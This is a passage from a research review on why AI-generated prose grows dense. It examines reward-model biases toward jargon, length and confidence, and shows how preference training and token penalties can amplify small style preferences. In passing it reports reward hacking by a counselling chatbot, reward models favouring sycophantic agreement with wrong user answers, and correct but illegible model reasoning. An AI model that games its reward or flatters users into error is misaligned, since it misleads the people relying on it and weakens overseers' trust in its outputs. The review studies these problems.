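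The design of the new pairs may explain this. The answer with jargon is the rejected one in every pair, so there are no examples of a technical term that helps. That answer had also been rejected before GPT-4o added the jargon, so the new pairs don't isolate the effect of jargon as well as the test pairs do. Some of the remaining disagreement is unavoidable, because the people themselves were unanimous on fewer than a third of the pairs. Still, a chemist asking about reaction rates needs technical terms, and a reward model that generally penalised them would favour worse answers for that chemist.

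The repair moved the skew rate by more than 25 points with about a thousand examples, so the original models' tolerance of jargon did not come from a fixed limit on what they could learn. Developers who look for this tolerance can change it with little data.

### When a formula rewards complexity openly

Most reward models output a single number, so nobody can see directly how much of it is due to complexity. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which NVIDIA released in 2024, is an exception. It predicts a separate rating for each of the five qualities in HelpSteer2, and NVIDIA recommended these weights for combining them:

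$$0.30\,\text{helpfulness} + 0.74\,\text{correctness} + 0.46\,\text{coherence} + 0.47\,\text{complexity} - 0.33\,\text{verbosity}$$

If two answers have the same ratings for everything except complexity, the one rated a point more complex scores 0.47 higher. An extra point of complexity raises the score more than an extra point of helpfulness does. The formula gives the best scores to answers that sound expert and stay short, which roughly describes dense prose.

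The weights overstate how much the formula rewards difficult wording. Complexity in HelpSteer2 covers depth of content as well as vocabulary, so an answer can earn a high rating by explaining something advanced in plain words. An answer that gains a point in both complexity and verbosity scores only 0.14 higher, so part of the complexity weight may offset the penalty on long answers. Since helpfulness and correctness ratings nearly always rise together, the small weight on helpfulness doesn't mean that helpfulness has little effect on the score.

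### Biases in newer reward models

The four models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested date from 2024. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, including several near the top of a public ranking. They didn't test jargon or reading difficulty, but their results show how much progress developers have made in reducing other biases.

Developers have tried harder to remove length bias than any other bias, and some have gone too far. Fein and colleagues took school maths problems with checkable answers and made a wordy version of each correct solution. The wordy versions averaged 477 words and the normal ones 171. An older reward model gave wordy correct answers an advantage over wrong ones. Several newer models put them at a disadvantage, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

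This overcorrection could favour harder text, because explaining a technical term takes more words than just using it. A reward model that penalises length but not jargon could therefore score an answer lower for including the explanation. None of these studies tested that combination, and a plain answer isn't necessarily longer.

The reward models still scored confident answers higher than they should have. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong answers fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same answer with a hedge. Hosking's annotators made a similar mistake when they found fewer errors in authoritative answers. Reward models can therefore respond to signs of expertise unrelated to correctness. Jargon could be another such sign,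 but in the jargon test the models only tolerated it.

Reward models trained in the same way can end up with different biases. Three of the five models came from the newer Skywork series, which applied the same training procedure to different language models. Fein and colleagues tested how often each one favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested, using only questions it got right without the suggestion. The rates were 24%, 31% and 43%. So part of a bias can come from the language model that a developer starts with, and measuring the labels alone won't reveal that part.

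Difficulty could also enter a reward model through the style of particular chatbots. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained one reward model on 25 different subsets of the same data, with each labelled pair included in 20 subsets and left out of 5. Comparing the two cases showed what the model could predict for unseen pairs and what it had only memorised. On the PRISM dataset, the reward model's performance depended most on which chatbots had written the answers. The reward model never received the chatbots' names, so it must have picked up their writing habits.

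If the best chatbot in a dataset also writes the densest prose, a reward model could learn to favour everything typical of that chatbot, including its density. This could happen even if the labels reflected no preference for difficulty, and an analysis of content might not reveal it. Verhoeven and colleagues included measures of complexity but grouped them with length, so their results don't isolate the effect of difficulty. Fein and colleagues found a weaker version of the style effect in current reward models. The average correlation between scores and how typical an answer was of a given language model was only about 0.1, but for some individual language models the correlation reached 0.2 to 0.4, either positive or negative.

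*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* describes a method in which a language model suggests possible biases and refines those suggestions through testing. The method found that a leading Skywork reward model often favours answers with redundant spacing and answers with invented content. A similar search could check whether reward models favour noun stacks or missing connecting words, which researchers might not think to test one at a time.

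Labels from experts don't prevent such problems. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) trained a counselling chatbot with a reward model that had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists. The chatbot developed a habit of asking several questions at once, which gives a distressed person more to keep track of. By the end of training, its rating for communication quality on an outside test had fallen from 3.29 at its best point to 2.52, while its rating for clinical accuracy had fallen only from 3.66 to 3.54. The reward model's score kept rising during this decline, so it was a poor guide to how well the chatbot communicated.

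Fein and colleagues also offer a fix that needs no retraining. They find the direction in the reward model's internal activity that separates, for example, long answers from short ones, and remove the activity along that direction before the model computes a score. In the older reward model, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. The fix didn't work for agreement with users, because removing the tendency to agree with wrong suggestions also weakened agreement with correct ones. Jargon may be hard to correct for a similar reason, since only some answers need technical terms.

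### What AI judges prefer

The jargon test also included three AI judges: GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Bharadwaj and colleagues told each judge to pick the better response or call a tie, then briefly justify the choice. They plotted the judges' rates for jargon but didn't print the numbers. They write that the judges differed most from people on length and vagueness, whereas jargon was one of the two worst features for the reward models. So the judges probably handled jargon better than the reward models did, though still not as people would. All three judges are old by now, and their results may not apply to current ones.

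*Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, an earlier study by Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024), suggests that AI judges may value clarity more than people do. The study analysed users' choices in about 5,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, along with the choices 32 language models made on the same pairs. It estimated how much each of 29 properties, including clarity and the use of complex words and sentences, raised an answer's chance of winning if the others stayed the same.

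On requests for advice, clarity was among the top three properties in GPT-4-Turbo's preferences, and complex wording was among the bottom three. That low rank doesn't necessarily mean that complex wording counted against a response, because a property with no effect can also rank near the bottom. Users seeking advice cared most about rich information, length and good formatting. Across the nine groups of questions in the main results, clarity was in GPT-4-Turbo's top three for four groups and in the users' top three for none.

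GPT-4-Turbo also rated the answers for these properties, which makes the result partly circular. If it tends to rate an answer as clear because it prefers that answer, clarity will appear to drive its choices. Four of the researchers checked a sample and agreed with 93.1% of the ratings for basic properties, so the ratings were at least reasonable. But people can also rate an answer as clear because they prefer it.

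The GPT-4 ratings in UltraFeedback slightly favoured answers that were harder to read, which seems to conflict with these results. But the UltraFeedback averages don't hold information and correctness constant, as the analysis by Li and colleagues does. GPT-4 may have favoured the harder answers for their content, even though their wording had no effect on the ratings or slightly lowered them.

AI judges can also recognise difficult prose. In the study by Cachola and colleagues, language models' ratings of reading ease were closer to readers' own than any formula's score. But the judges in the jargon test were given no instruction to consider ease and no description of the reader. Without that description, a judge can't determine whether a term like "hemodynamic homeostasis" is suitable, since it would suit a cardiologist but confuse someone who asked why they should exercise.

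## How training could turn a slight preference into a strong habit

A reward model could give jargon a bonus too small to notice in any single score, and training a language model on those scores could still fill most of its answers with jargon.

### How a small bonus grows

The training objective, average score minus β times the drift from the starting model, has a known best solution for each prompt:

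$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

The trained model's probability for an answer is proportional to its original probability times exp(reward / β). *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives this in a few lines. Differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each answer, require the probabilities to add up to 1, and set the result to zero. This gives

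$$\log \pi^*(y) = \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y) + \frac{r(y)}{\beta} + c$$

where $c$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. Physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), language-model researchers largely rediscovered results that control theorists had already published in the 2000s.

The constant cancels when we compare two kinds of answer. If jargon adds a bonus $b$ to the score of otherwise equal answers, then

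$$\text{new odds of jargon} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\,b/\beta}$$

The 54.4% win rate for jargon in the Skywork sample corresponds to a reward bonus of ln(54.4/45.6), or about 0.18. If the starting model uses jargon in 20% of its answers (odds of 0.25), training at β = 0.1 would raise the odds to 1.46, which means jargon in 59% of answers.

| β | Odds of jargon multiplied by | Share of answers with jargon |
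|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 5.8 | 59% |
| 0.05 | 34 | 90% |

At β = 1, training multiplies the odds against a plain answer by 54.4/45.6 once. At β = 0.1, it does the equivalent of multiplying them by that ratio ten times, and at β = 0.05, twenty times. Training could therefore produce a model that seldom writes plain answers, even though labellers chose them almost half the time.

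These values of β are realistic for DPO. *Structured Style-Rewrite with Chain-of-Thought Planning for Low-Resource Character Dialogue* (2026) calls 0.1 the standard default and warns that smaller values risk over-optimisation. With a separate reward model, the value of β means less by itself, because doubling all the scores has the same effect as halving β.

Training magnifies a reward model's preference in either direction, so it can also reduce jargon. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' jargon test, at most 44% of individual votes went to jargon. If a reward model learned a 44% win rate correctly, the same arithmetic shows that training at β = 0.1 would cut jargon from 20% of answers to about 2%.

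The effect also depends on the starting model. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the same formula to study why chatbots agree with users' mistakes. They show that for any trait an answer either has or lacks, the change is small if the starting model almost always or almost never shows it. If only 1% of the starting model's answers contained jargon, the 0.18 bonus at β = 0.1 would raise that share to less than 6%.

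### Where the example could go wrong

The 59% figure depends on three assumptions: that answers with and without jargon are otherwise alike, that the reward model gives higher scores for the jargon itself, and that training reaches the best solution.

Answers with and without jargon can be "otherwise alike" even if some are far more accurate than others. As long as accuracy varies in the same way in both groups, its effect cancels out. But a small difference in how the scores vary can have a large effect, because Shapira and colleagues show that the outcome depends on the average of exp(reward / β) within each group, and the highest scores contribute the most to that average.

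Two invented cases show how much this can change the result at β = 0.1:

- Scores follow bell curves, and jargon adds 0.18 on average. The standard deviation is 0.50 for answers with jargon and 0.54 for plain ones. The best plain answers now outscore the best jargon-filled ones often enough that jargon falls from 20% to about 15%.
- A tenth of the answers with jargon are so opaque that they beat a plain answer once in 100 comparisons. The rest win 60.3% of the time. The overall win rate is still 54.4%, but jargon rises to 94%, because training drops the opaque answers and keeps the others.

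So a win rate alone can't predict how far a habit will grow, or even whether it will grow.

The assumption that the reward model rewards jargon itself is the most doubtful of the three, because the reward models in the jargon test did not give it higher scores overall. If a reward model rewards accuracy instead, training will increase jargon only to the extent that accurate answers contain it.

Finally, real training only approximates the best solution. A run that stops early will usually change the model less than the formula predicts, but training can also change it more. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that are either 0 or 1 and predicts that, if the model can't represent the ideal mix of answers, a small β can make it concentrate on a few high-scoring outputs. If something similar happens with learned rewards, the model's style could depend on which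 outputs those are.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether choosing replies by reward score makes the higher-scoring behavior more common, though they studied agreement with users instead of jargon. For each factual question in which the user had suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of these prompts. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies to choose from grew, agreement became more common on prompts where it had scored higher on average, and rarer on prompts where correction had.

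They also work out the smallest correction that would stop a trait from becoming more common, which is a fixed penalty on every answer that has it. In the worked example, the penalty is the 0.18 that jargon had gained. They haven't tried the correction in training, and it needs a reliable detector for the trait. It would also keep jargon at the starting model's 20%, even if that was already too much for most readers.

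### How tuned models write differently

If training amplifies a slight preference in this way, the effect should show up when we compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the tuned version that developers make from it.

Reinhart, Markey and colleagues made this comparison for Meta's Llama 3 in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024, later published in *PNAS*). They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, including news, fiction, academic writing and speech. They gave each model the first passage, asked it to write about 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the human author's second passage on 66 features of grammar and vocabulary.

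The base models used most of these features at close to human rates. The tuned models had a noun-heavy style that packs more information into each sentence. They used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development") at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate, and present participial clauses (such as "leaning on his agility") at 2 to 5 times. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has no public base version, was among the most extreme. Larger models had much the same style as smaller ones.

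Nominalisations lengthen words and hide who is doing what, so this style is probably harder to read, but Reinhart and colleagues didn't measure that. Some of their results suggest the opposite. For example, GPT-4o used the passive without a named agent about half as often as people did.

The style isn't confined to models from 2024. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) had three models revise human essays. Even when supposed to make minimal edits, the models increased adjectives by 40–87% and cut pronouns by 31–56%. Human revisers typically changed the rate of any part of speech by less than 5%.

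Other studies have also found the contrast between base and tuned models. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) had both kinds of model continue the same human texts at similar lengths. A leading AI detector flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' continuations and 9.2% of the base models'. But a detector responds to anything typical of chatbots, including very regular structure, which may well make a text easier to read.

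*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports a conflicting result. Across four pairs of base and tuned models, the two kinds didn't differ significantly in their overall distance from human style. Four pairs is a small sample, and two models can be equally far from human style for different reasons. Base models, for example, tend to get stuck repeating themselves. One of the Llama base models that Reinhart and colleagues tested wrote "Deborah" 308 times in a single text. The distance also depends on how a model chooses words. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that GPT-3.5 matched human style very well when it chose words with some randomness, and very badly when it always took the most likely word.

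### Why this doesn't single out preference labels

A clear difference between a base model and its tuned version could come from preference labels, but it could also come from the example answers that tuning usually starts with. If those answers are full of nominalisations, the model will learn to write that way before it is trained on any preference labels. Reinhart and colleagues say that the cause can't be narrowed down further, because the companies haven't published the details of their tuning.

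Example answers alone can change a model's style. *LLM See, LLM Do* (2024) trained models on answers written by other models, without any preference labels. Two readability measures changed by around 8%, and in some cases the answers more than doubled in length. But if the example answers come from a chatbot that has already had preference training, a new model can inherit habits that began with that chatbot's preference labels.

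To separate the two, researchers need copies of one model saved after each stage of training, which the developers of the open Olmo models have released. *Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used these copies to continue short stories and measured, among other things, how unevenly each story moves between topics. Human authors linger on some topics and leave others abruptly. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the base model's continuations were 8% less uneven than the human ones. Training on example answers widened the gap to 15%, and preference training widened it again. Both stages therefore contributed, although some of the first increase may come from the switch from continuing raw text to following an instruction. This measure captures variety rather than reading difficulty, but the result shows that preference labels don't explain every change after the base model.

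### Whether raters like the words that models overuse

To look for a link in another way, Tom Juzek and Zina Ward, of Florida State University, asked whether raters reward words that tuned models habitually use, such as "delve", "intricate" and "underscore", which became much more common in scientific abstracts after ChatGPT appeared.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) first asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without such words. The raters had no significant preference overall, but they disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI. The researchers also suspected that their method had affected the results, since making ChatGPT use a word that doesn't suit the content produces a worse abstract.

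Juzek and Ward's follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), avoids that problem. They had the base and tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 medical abstracts, then listed the words the tuned version used more. The verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 uses per million words in the base version to 124.9 in the tuned version, a 29-fold increase. "Nuanced" rose more than 80-fold, but that figure is very imprecise because the base version used the word only about once in 2.3 million words.

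The researchers then had the tuned model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, without requiring any particular words. After removing versions that contained notorious words like "delve", they picked 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version that had many of the listed overused words and one that had few. They recruited 400 raters, mostly in Africa, because technology companies often hire labellers in the Global South. They excluded nearly half the raters for failing attention or speed checks or not finishing enough of the task. Of the 4,039 remaining ratings, 52.4% favoured the version with more of the overused words.

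This preference could be due to chance. The main test gives a p-value below 0.01, but it treats all the ratings as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs and each pair got about 135 ratings. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for these repeated ratings. It gives the same 52.4%, with a p-value below 0.001, but that p-value comes from testing whether the figure differs from zero, although 50% is what no preference would give. Comparing the model's figures with 50% gives a p-value of about 0.13.

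Even if the preference is real, it is probably too small to explain the overuse by itself. A 52.4% win rate corresponds to a reward bonus of about 0.10. At β = 0.1, that would make a rare word about 2.6 times as common. A 29-fold increase would require a β of about 0.03. It would actually have to be even lower, because the versions in each pair differed by more than one word. Real labellers may have had a stronger preference than these raters, or example answers may have caused much of the overuse.

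The word whose use increased most, "nuanced", also fits this explanation badly. When the version with more overused words contained "nuanced", raters chose that version only 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only after collecting the data. They suggest that the word may have stood out to raters and put them off, as "delve" had. If so, preferences measured in 2025 are a poor guide to what labellers liked a few years earlier.

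Juzek and Ward suggest that hurried raters take such words as a sign of quality, which is close to the signalling account. But many of these words aren't especially hard. Someone who reads medical abstracts would have little trouble with "underscore", so preferring it wouldn't mean preferring difficult prose.

### Measuring reading difficulty before and after

The direct test would be to train a model on ordinary preference labels and compare how hard its answers are to read before and after training, at similar lengths. The closest experiments each leave out part of this test.

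*Unified Preference Optimization* (2024) measured the reading level of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model after preference training. Its answers averaged a grade level of 9.2. Adding a reward for a suitable reading level to the same training lowered the average to 7.0. GPT-4 rated the easier answers at least as highly for safety, helpfulness and conciseness, scoring them 47.1 against 41.8, with a margin of error of more than four points on each score. The original model's answers were therefore about two grades harder than they needed to be for a good rating from this AI judge. The comparison can't show whether preference training had raised the reading level, because both models had been through it.

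In *RephQA* (2025), a study of answers to public health questions, training rewarded readability directly. The most effective version lowered the answers' grade level by 41.4% on average, so reading difficulty responds strongly to a reward that depends on it. However, the answers often became less accurate, particularly when the question asked for a fact or a suggestion, which suggests that some difficult wording carries content.

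How developers build the pairs also matters. *CEFR-oriented Russian Text Simplification Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used DPO to teach models to rewrite Russian texts for learners at a given level. One set of pairs didn't account for whether the rejected text was too hard or too easy for the target level. Training on it made the simplifications slightly worse than those of the untrained model. Among the smaller datasets, a set in which some rejected texts were too hard and others too easy gave the most consistent results. Ordinary preference labels are similar to the first set in that they don't record whether an answer lost because it was too hard, too easy or wrong.

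## Whether training for correct, short answers explains dense AI prose

In 2026, people who work with AI coding agents nicknamed the agents' writing style "Claudish", after Anthropic's Claude models. In the University of Waterloo's *Q and A with the Experts*, the computer scientist Yuntian Deng describes it as very concise statements about fairly complicated relationships, written in compact technical vocabulary such as "gated on" and "load-bearing". A frustrated user writing on slhck.info quotes "Cap the study-lifecycle handlers so a hung study can't wedge the deep-link". That sentence scores between 61 and 78 on Flesch Reading Ease, depending on how a program counts the hyphenated words, so it counts as plain English under the formula.

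A preference for long words and long answers wouldn't obviously produce a phrase like that. In October 2026, Clark and colleagues proposed a different cause, training with verifiable rewards. Human language developed under pressure to communicate, and a model that imitates human text picks up its habits. Verifiable rewards remove that pressure, because a correct answer earns the same reward whether or not anyone can follow it. Limits on how much text a model can handle then favour wording that fits more information into fewer tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). Clark and colleagues think human feedback is less likely to cause this compression, because it has tended to reward longer outputs.

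The point about human feedback holds better for older systems than for recent ones. Longer answers won more often in all four datasets that Hauptvogel and colleagues measured. But several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised wordy correct solutions, so preference training can now favour short text too.

### AI prose compared with human writing and with translations

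Clark and colleagues collected text from 14 models. Nine were at or near the frontier: four Claude models, three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and the open-weight GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The other five were small open models from the Llama and Olmo families.

Twelve of the models each held ten conversations on everyday topics, such as getting a first dog, with another Claude model playing the user. The nine larger models also looked for bugs in five public software projects and explained their fixes to a simulated owner who didn't know all the code. All 14 models wrote essays on seven school assignments. The researchers compared the chats with film and television subtitles, the coding sessions with Stack Exchange posts, and the essays with 2,934 highly graded essays by American students in grades 6 to 12.

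All nine larger models used rare word combinations more often than the human writers did, and more often paired inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject. Most also stacked more nouns, left more distance between linked words, and in conversation used more object relative clauses without "that".

The finding about all nine models rests on the essays, because the study gives no human figures for those two features in chat or coding. School essays are a low baseline, since a newspaper columnist would probably use more unusual word pairs than a 14-year-old. But the researchers left in the students' spelling mistakes, and a misspelled word creates pairs that don't occur in the reference text. This makes the students' writing look less predictable and the gap smaller. The subtitles don't match the chats well because they are written for actors to speak, and speech usually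 has simpler grammar than writing.

In a second comparison, Clark and colleagues tried to hold the content constant by using a translation model to put each AI sentence into Japanese and then back into English. If a feature became rarer after translation, they concluded that the AI model had used it in place of another wording with the same meaning. In all three settings, rare word pairs were more common in the original text than in the translations for almost all the larger models. Nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and clauses without "that" mostly followed the same pattern. Noun stacks did so in chat and coding, but in the essays they changed significantly for only two models.

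Translation programs tend to replace unusual phrases with common ones, so round-trip translation would probably make a good human column plainer too. The study reports no such test on human writing. As a partial control, text from the Llama models and two of the three Olmo models changed least, so the procedure doesn't affect all text equally. The comparison therefore shows that the larger models write less conventionally than the small ones, but not that they do so compared with a skilled person.

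The result for "that" needs particular care because Japanese has no equivalent of the "that" in "the house that the builders finished". The translation program therefore includes or omits the word regardless of whether the original text had it. The round trip shows that AI models leave it out more often than this program does, but people may do so too.

None of these comparisons involved readers. The claim that the prose is harder to understand relies on earlier research that associates these features with reading effort. The evidence is strongest for unpredictable wording, which all nine models overuse, and weaker for the distance between linked words in ordinary prose.

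### Comparing versions of the same model

Among Olmo models of the same size, the effects of round-trip translation were larger for the instruct model, which developers tune to follow instructions, than for the base model. They were larger still for Olmo Think, which reasons at length before it answers. Olmo Think resembled the frontier models. Clark and colleagues' explanation predicts this order, because training for reasoning relies heavily on verifiable rewards.

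The comparison doesn't isolate those rewards because the two tuned versions also learned from different example answers and preference pairs. A formatting problem also caused Olmo Think to use its built-in instructions in chat and essays instead of the instructions the other models received.

The Llama model's developers tuned it with example answers and preference pairs, and Reinhart and colleagues found a noun-heavy style in tuned models of the same series. Yet in this study, its use of rare word pairs and unusual verbs stayed close to that in the student essays. Preference training can apparently produce a noun-heavy style without the newer kind of density. But this Llama model dates from 2024 and is far smaller than the frontier models, and either difference could matter.

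The largest change between two versions was a drop in features linked to difficulty. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, scored lower than Opus 5 on these features in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of them the 95% intervals didn't overlap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes the model as a major step up from Opus 5 in performance, so greater ability doesn't require denser prose.

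Opus 5.5 became easier to read while using about 16% fewer tokens than Opus 5. Clark and colleagues paid $2.05 for its essays and $3.04 for the same number from Opus 5, and the price per token had fallen by 20%. The token count includes reasoning that readers don't see, so the essays themselves may not have become shorter. Still, a model can use fewer tokens overall and write less densely.

### A penalty for every token

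To test the cause directly, Clark and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. An automatic check decided whether each sentence was correct and properly formatted. The reward was

$$R = \text{correct} \times \text{format} - \lambda \times \text{tokens}$$

where "correct" and "format" are each 0 or 1, and λ is the penalty for each token. Each event allowed a choice of wording. For example, the model could write "knew the answer was wrong" or "knew that the answer was wrong", and "the book the professor wrote" or "the book that the professor wrote". Both versions passed the check, but the shorter one lost less reward.

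The formula for how a jargon bonus grows in training applies here too. Leaving out "that" saves one token, so the bonus for leaving it out is λ.

The researchers ran the experiment with β, the strength of the pull towards the starting model, at 0.04 and at zero. At 0.04, a penalty of 0.01 per token should multiply the odds of leaving out "that" by 1.3, a penalty of 0.03 by 2.1, and a penalty of 0.1 by 12. A model that started with even odds would then leave the word out 56%, 68% or 92% of the time, respectively.

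In the runs with β at 0.04, the preference for short versions rose gradually with the penalty. With β at zero, even the smallest penalty made the model leave out "that" more than 98% of the time in both constructions. People are more likely to include "that" when what follows is hard to predict, which is when a reader needs the most help.

When there was no token penalty (β = 0) and only correctness was rewarded, the share of short versions ended up anywhere from 0% to 100%, depending on the random starting conditions. The wording shifted consistently towards short forms only when the penalty was applied.

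The habit spread to some constructions that the model hadn't practised. It also left out "that" in phrases like "sure that the door was locked" and "spoke slowly so that we could follow along". It spread much less to constructions that didn't involve "that". Clark and colleagues tested four of these:

- The model shifted from "the roof of the old house" towards "the old house's roof", but only with β at zero.
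- It didn't shift from passive sentences to shorter active ones.
- It didn't shift from "in order to" towards "to".
- It already nearly always preferred "all the cookies" to "all of the cookies", so there was little room for change.

The model learned to leave out "that", but showed little sign of compressing text more generally. The task gave it no opportunity to develop noun stacks like "study-lifecycle handlers". Many of the short versions aren't hard to read. "Gave his wife a gift" is as clear as "gave a gift to his wife". But leaving out "that" can cause a brief misreading. In "knew the answer was wrong", a reader may think the person knew the answer until reaching "was wrong". The experiment shows convincingly that a length penalty can change grammar, but it used a 1.5-billion-parameter model writing single sentences, so it gives only limited evidence about the style of Opus 5.

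### Whether developers apply this pressure

Length penalties are common in published research on reasoning models. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) calls them a primary strategy for making reasoning more efficient. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a typical formula, in which a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores 1 minus a small amount for each token. These penalties are meant to stop models from reasoning too long about easy questions.

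Much of that reasoning never reaches the user, so a penalty on it would affect visible prose only if the model carried the compressed style over into its answers. The slhck.info post gives some anecdotal support for such carryover, as its author found the compressed half-sentences more common after Claude had spent a long time reasoning or using tools.

Developers can also penalise the length of the answer. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that without a penalty, answers grew rapidly during training while the reasoning stayed about the same length. The researchers attribute this to a reward that the model could exploit by writing more. With the penalty, the answers were shorter. A developer whose reward favours long answers therefore has a reason to penalise length. But frontier AI companies haven't published enough about their training for outsiders to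 know whether they do this, how strongly, or in which parts of the text.

### Correct solutions that people couldn't follow

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did test readers in an earlier OpenAI experiment, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They trained a GPT-4-family model on school maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Contractors then had 45 seconds to decide whether each of its solutions was valid. They could reliably tell good solutions from bad ones before the model's training, but were slower and less accurate afterwards, especially on problems that the model often got wrong.

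This supports the part of Clark and colleagues' argument about correctness, because a reward for correctness alone made the text harder for people to use. It doesn't support the part about brevity, because the reward included no length penalty and the solutions grew longer as the model began solving each problem in several ways. Later in training, the solutions became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct.

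Drift may explain dense AI prose better than compression does. A commenter on the LessWrong post *the unintelligibility is ours notes on chain of thought* argues this about OpenAI's o3, which wrote phrases like "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions" in its reasoning. Repeating a word doesn't shorten the text, so the commenter thinks o3's style drifted because nothing rewarded it for staying humanlike. The style drifted in much the same way in Clark and colleagues' runs without a token penalty, though only between two normal constructions.

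Kirchner and colleagues also found a way to keep the solutions readable. They trained a much smaller model to predict whether a solution was correct, and rewarded the large model for correct solutions that convinced the small one. The large model also practised writing convincing wrong solutions, which taught the small model to spot errors. In its correct-answer role, the large model had become more accurate by the end, and people could judge its solutions as well as they could at the start. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give its accuracy as 60%, compared with 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

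Kim and Lee avoided this loss of accuracy by using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution so that a smaller model could check it. The solver got 57.0% of a set of school maths problems right, and 56.9% were still right after rewriting. Their version of the single-model method got only 22.3% right. The rewritten solutions generally became shorter and more structured during training, which suggests that cutting words can help a reader, but Kim and Lee didn't test the solutions on people.

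Other work since then finds that training for correctness sometimes makes reasoning harder to use, but not always. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a small model on 40 kinds of puzzle. On 17 of them, training made it harder for a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On some puzzles the trained model seemed to need no written reasoning, so it could write a vague plan and still get the answer right. Adding a reward for usable reasoning fixed the problem without lowering accuracy.

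*Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) compared 84,000 pieces of reasoning from 12 models by giving incomplete versions to weaker models and asking them to finish the task. The reasoning that helped least came from the best-performing models and the most efficient ones. The result for efficient models fits the idea that saving words makes text harder to use. But the readers were AI models, and reasoning that skips steps is different from a dense answer to a user.

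### Writing for other AI models

Jackson Kernion, an Anthropic engineer who works on tuning Claude, has offered a third explanation. According to IT之家's *Anthropic工程师解释为何Claude写作变差* (2026), a Chinese news report on his remarks, he said that the models after Claude Opus 4.6 had more training in maths and code and a lot of practice writing technical explanations for other AI models. A language model can keep far more of a text in working memory than a person can, so prose that suits it may be much too dense for people. Kernion's remedy is to increase the reward for concise, readable explanations as maths and code training grows. He thinks Opus 5.5 has a better balance, though he doesn't claim it writes better than Opus 4.6.

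Unlike outsiders, Kernion knows how Anthropic trains its models. But he gave no measurements, and he spoke the day after Anthropic released the model he praised.

A side result from Kirchner and colleagues fits his account. People could easily check solutions written to convince a much smaller model, but not solutions written to convince a model of the same size. The researchers caution that their training settings may partly explain this difference. If the difference is real, how easily people can check a solution depends heavily on the ability of the model it was written to convince.

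Kernion's account also makes the two main hypotheses harder to separate. If an AI judge compared two explanations and chose the one it rated more useful, its choice would be a preference label. If it rated dense text as more useful, those labels would reward text that is harder to read. But if the reward depended on whether another model could use the explanation to complete a task, it would be closer to a verifiable reward. Kernion's reported remarks don't make clear which kind of reward Anthropic used.

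### Which pattern current models show

If preference labels cause dense AI prose, current models should use long words and write long answers. If pressure to keep answers short causes it, they should leave out optional words and use more noun stacks and nouns turned into verbs.

| Feature | Expected from preference labels | Expected from pressure on length | Current models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long, formal words | More | More only where they save tokens | Common in AI-written research abstracts |
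| Optional "that" | No reason to omit it | Omitted | Omitted more often than in translations |
| Noun stacks | No clear prediction | More | More than in translations, in chat and coding |
| Nouns as verbs | No clear prediction | More | More than in translations |
| Whole answers | Longer | Shorter | Many complaints that they are too long |

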